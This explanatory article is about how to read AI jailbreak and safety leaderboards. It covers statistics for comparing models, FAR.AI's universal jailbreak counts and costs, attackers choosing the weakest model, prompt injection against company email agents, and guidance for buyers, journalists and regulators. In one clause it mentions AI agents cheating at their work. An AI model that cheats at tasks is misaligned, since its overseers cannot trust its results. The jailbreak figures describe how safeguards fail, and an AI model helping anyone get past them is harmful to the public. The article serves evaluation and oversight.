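To show that model A failed less often than model B in a given test, the tester has to give both models the same requests and the same number of attempts, use the same judge, and publish the results. Most leaderboards do this for models they tested in the same round. A leaderboard doesn't meet these conditions if it puts an old score under a new date, as F5 apparently did, or gives one model 300 more probes than the model next to it, as 0DIN did.

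The claim that model A resists a class of attack better than model B is a prediction about attacks nobody has run yet. Supporting it requires a fair sample of that class, enough attempts to rule out luck, and a check of the judge's errors on each model. FAR.AI comes closest to supplying all three. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 attacks at random from a defined pool and had people label 600 responses. The judge missed 24.7% of the real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those against Grok 4.3, so its misses can't explain much of a gap between the two.

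The labels are less informative about Claude and GPT, because preliminary runs produced few successes against either for the judge to miss. The labels also came from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the Grok, Claude and GPT flagships that FAR.AI ranked. An unusually poor judge could in theory have missed some of Claude's failures, but it is hard to believe that it missed hundreds.

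Showing that a model meets a minimum standard is even harder if the standard prohibits some kind of failure, because the tester then has to rule that failure out. Finding fewer failures than in a rival model isn't enough. FAR.AI's minimum standard requires that no known or easily discovered combination of its listed techniques can reliably get a model to help with weapons or hacking. FAR.AI tested only a sample of those combinations, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model meets the standard.

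No current ranking supports the claim that one model is safer overall than another. That claim would require valid results for every harm that matters, under the conditions in which people will use the models, and agreement on how much each harm counts. Developers and governments lack that agreement even for jailbreaks. When Anthropic proposed a way to grade them, it wrote that there is "no agreed-upon framework for describing a given jailbreak's severity".

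A ranking would not need to weight different harms if one model did better than another on all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to that against Gemini 4 Neon on Gray Swan's tracker, with lower rates for chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating. But Google's newest models do well on prompt injection, so a buyer has to decide how much that matters before calling either model safer.

### How many attempts it takes to separate two models

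Even a narrow comparison can need a surprisingly large test. In Gray Swan's chemical misuse test, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% of the time against GPT-6.2 Sol. To tell two such rates apart, the number of independent attempts a tester needs for each model is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The usual choice of z₁ = 1.96 accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (5% significance). Setting z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). The squared sum of the two is about 7.85, and the bracket comes to 0.0138 + 0.0225 = 0.0363, so

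n = 7.85 × 0.0363 ÷ 0.009² ≈ 3,500

In 3,500 attempts against each model, the tester would expect about 49 successes against Astra and 80 against Sol. The tracker's front page gives neither the number of attempts nor a margin of error for this test, so a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether Astra's lead is due to chance.

Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer attempts. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 5.7%, and about 290 attempts per model would be enough to distinguish it from Astra's.

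These figures assume that every attempt is independent, which isn't true when a tester sends the same prompt several times. If a prompt works once, it is more likely to work again, so each repeat adds less information than a new prompt would. A common correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of attempts per prompt and r is the correlation between attempts that share one. With ten attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, and the tester needs 9,800 attempts per model. Sending the same prompts to both models can recover some of that loss, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other.

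Ranking a whole table takes more testing than comparing two models. The chemical table has 54 models, which form 1,431 pairs. If all 54 were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 72 false "significant" differences. To keep the chance of any false difference in the table to at most 5%, a tester could divide the 5% threshold for each pair by 1,431. Comparing Astra and Sol would then take about 11,000 independent attempts per model instead of 3,500.

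Gray Swan's November contest had 5.7 million attempts, or roughly 220,000 for each of the 26 models tested. If the attempts were all independent, that would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between two models that fail around 2% of the time. Few buyers should care about a gap that small, so a published ranking should give the size of the gap as well as evidence that it is real.

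### Ranks, tiers and minimum standards

A safety ranking doesn't show how far apart the models scored. The model in second place may trail the leader by 0.03 points or by 30. Models in the middle of the ranking can also swap places when the tester changes the scoring.

Tiers avoid some of this by grouping models that a test can't reliably separate. They suit FAR.AI's results, where two models had hundreds of universal jailbreaks and two had none. When scores are spread more evenly, the boundaries become arbitrary. Suppose three models fail 14, 23 and 33 times in 1,000 independent attempts. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 14 and 33, but it could easily explain the gap between 23 and either of the others. The middle model could go in either tier, so whoever sets the boundary decides whether its developer can advertise a top-tier rating.

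A minimum standard grades each model pass or fail instead of comparing it with the others. All the models can pass or all can fail, whereas a ranking always puts one model first, even if every model is weak. Developers can also see from a standard exactly what to fix. But once a model passes, its developer gets no credit for improving it further, as it would in a ranking.

Failing FAR.AI's standard is more informative than passing it. Timm and colleagues say that a failing model certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, because other companies already use publicly described defences that would have stopped the attacks tested. They don't say that a passing model is secure, because they didn't test adaptive attacks or other harms. Passing also doesn't show that a model is useful, since one that refused everything would pass.

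The test can also overlook serious weaknesses because FAR.AI counts an attack as universal only if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests. An attack that worked on 50 of 72 requests (69%) would not count, though it would be very useful to a criminal. The judge's misses raise the effective cut-off. If the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other responses, as it did in the check against human labels, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to register at 75%. The judge presumably misses fewer successes when an attack works well, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost 700 universal jailbreaks between them. Still, a model could pass with weaknesses that a better judge would have counted.

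### Attackers can choose the weakest model

A safety ranking draws attention to the leader, but an attacker has more use for the model in last place. Timm and colleagues warn that a terrorist who can't get past one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. By their estimates, an attacker who could use any of the four flagships would pay $58, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 a thousand times harder to break, the price would still be $58. If xAI brought Grok 4.5 up to FAR.AI's standard, the price would rise to $278, the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

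Open-weight models limit how difficult jailbreaking can become. In its *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak already shared on social media for the previous version worked unchanged on the new one. DeepSeek can fix its next release, but it can't patch the copies people have downloaded.

A poorly guarded model is useful to an attacker only if it is capable enough for the task. If only the best-defended models are capable enough, their safeguards make a real difference to overall misuse. Attackers can partly get around this by combining models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), weak models paired with a frontier model produced vulnerable code more often than either kind did alone. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's refusals prevent it from contributing to misuse.

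Some evidence also comes from real attackers. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes a University of Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, which found that factions of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram used leading AI systems to prepare, carry out and review military missions. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the products included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Grok and DeepSeek. This mix of tools supports the worry that one company's refusals won't stop a determined group. But the members evidently didn't all go straight to the model with the weakest safeguards, so the safeguards on popular products probably still stop or delay some people.

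The weakest-model argument is about the total amount of misuse in the world, but a company's own risk depends much more on which model it buys. An attacker who hides instructions in an email to a company's AI agent has to get past the model the company installed, because they can't switch the agent to a weaker one. The choice of model also affects how likely an agent is to cheat at its work, or a customer service chatbot to give a distressed user dangerous advice. A buyer directly protects its own data by picking a model that resists prompt injection, whereas picking the leader of a bioweapons ranking may barely affect the chance of a biological attack.

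### Choosing a model for a company

A company should start with the harm it could actually suffer and ignore rankings for anything else. It then needs three facts from the vendor or the tester:

- which version was tested, and with which filters and standing instructions;
- how often attacks succeeded when the attacker had a realistic number of attempts;
- how often the model refused harmless requests like the company's own.

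The company can then run a small test on its own system. Suppose it sends its email agent 300 different messages with hidden instructions and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true success rate for messages of that kind is probably below 1%. If 1,000 such messages arrive in a year, up to about 10 could still succeed, so the company should also limit what the agent can do without approval. If two models do about equally well on this test, the company can reasonably choose between them on price or ability.

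### Reporting a ranking

A journalist has less time than a buyer and usually can't repeat the test. A few questions to the tester will catch most of the serious mistakes:

- What did a model have to do to count as having failed?
- How many attempts did each model face, and is the gap larger than the margin of error?
- Did every model face the same test in the same month?
- Who paid for the test, and does the tester sell anything to the companies it ranks?

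One sentence is often enough to state which models and attacks a result covers. "Claude is safer than Grok" is a broader claim than FAR.AI's results can support. A reporter could write that FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks on each of four models in July and found hundreds that reliably got help with weapons or hacking from Grok 4.5, but none that did so from Claude Fable 5. If the tester won't say how many attempts it made, the reporter should leave out any ranking based on a small gap.

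### Setting a requirement

A regulator shouldn't require a model to reach a certain rank. Ranks can change when a rival improves, and a company could comply without making its own product any safer. A fixed minimum safety standard is better, and the weakest-model argument implies that it should cover every sufficiently capable model on the market, including the less popular ones. For open-weight models, the test has to come before release, because the developer can't recall the model afterwards.

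A rule that requires companies to evaluate their models should also specify what counts as valid evidence. Otherwise, a developer can choose the requests, the judge and the threshold that make its model look best. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols.

Companies' own policies don't fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

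Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on the work of Salaudeen and colleagues, suggests first asking exactly what someone is claiming. For a safety requirement, the regulator should then ask for the numerical threshold, the attack budget and the judge's error rates on the model in question. It should make the developer commit to the test procedure before seeing results, and have someone else choose the test requests so that the developer can't train on them. It also needs to know which changes to the model or its filters will trigger a new test, because a company can weaken a filter the day after the model passes.
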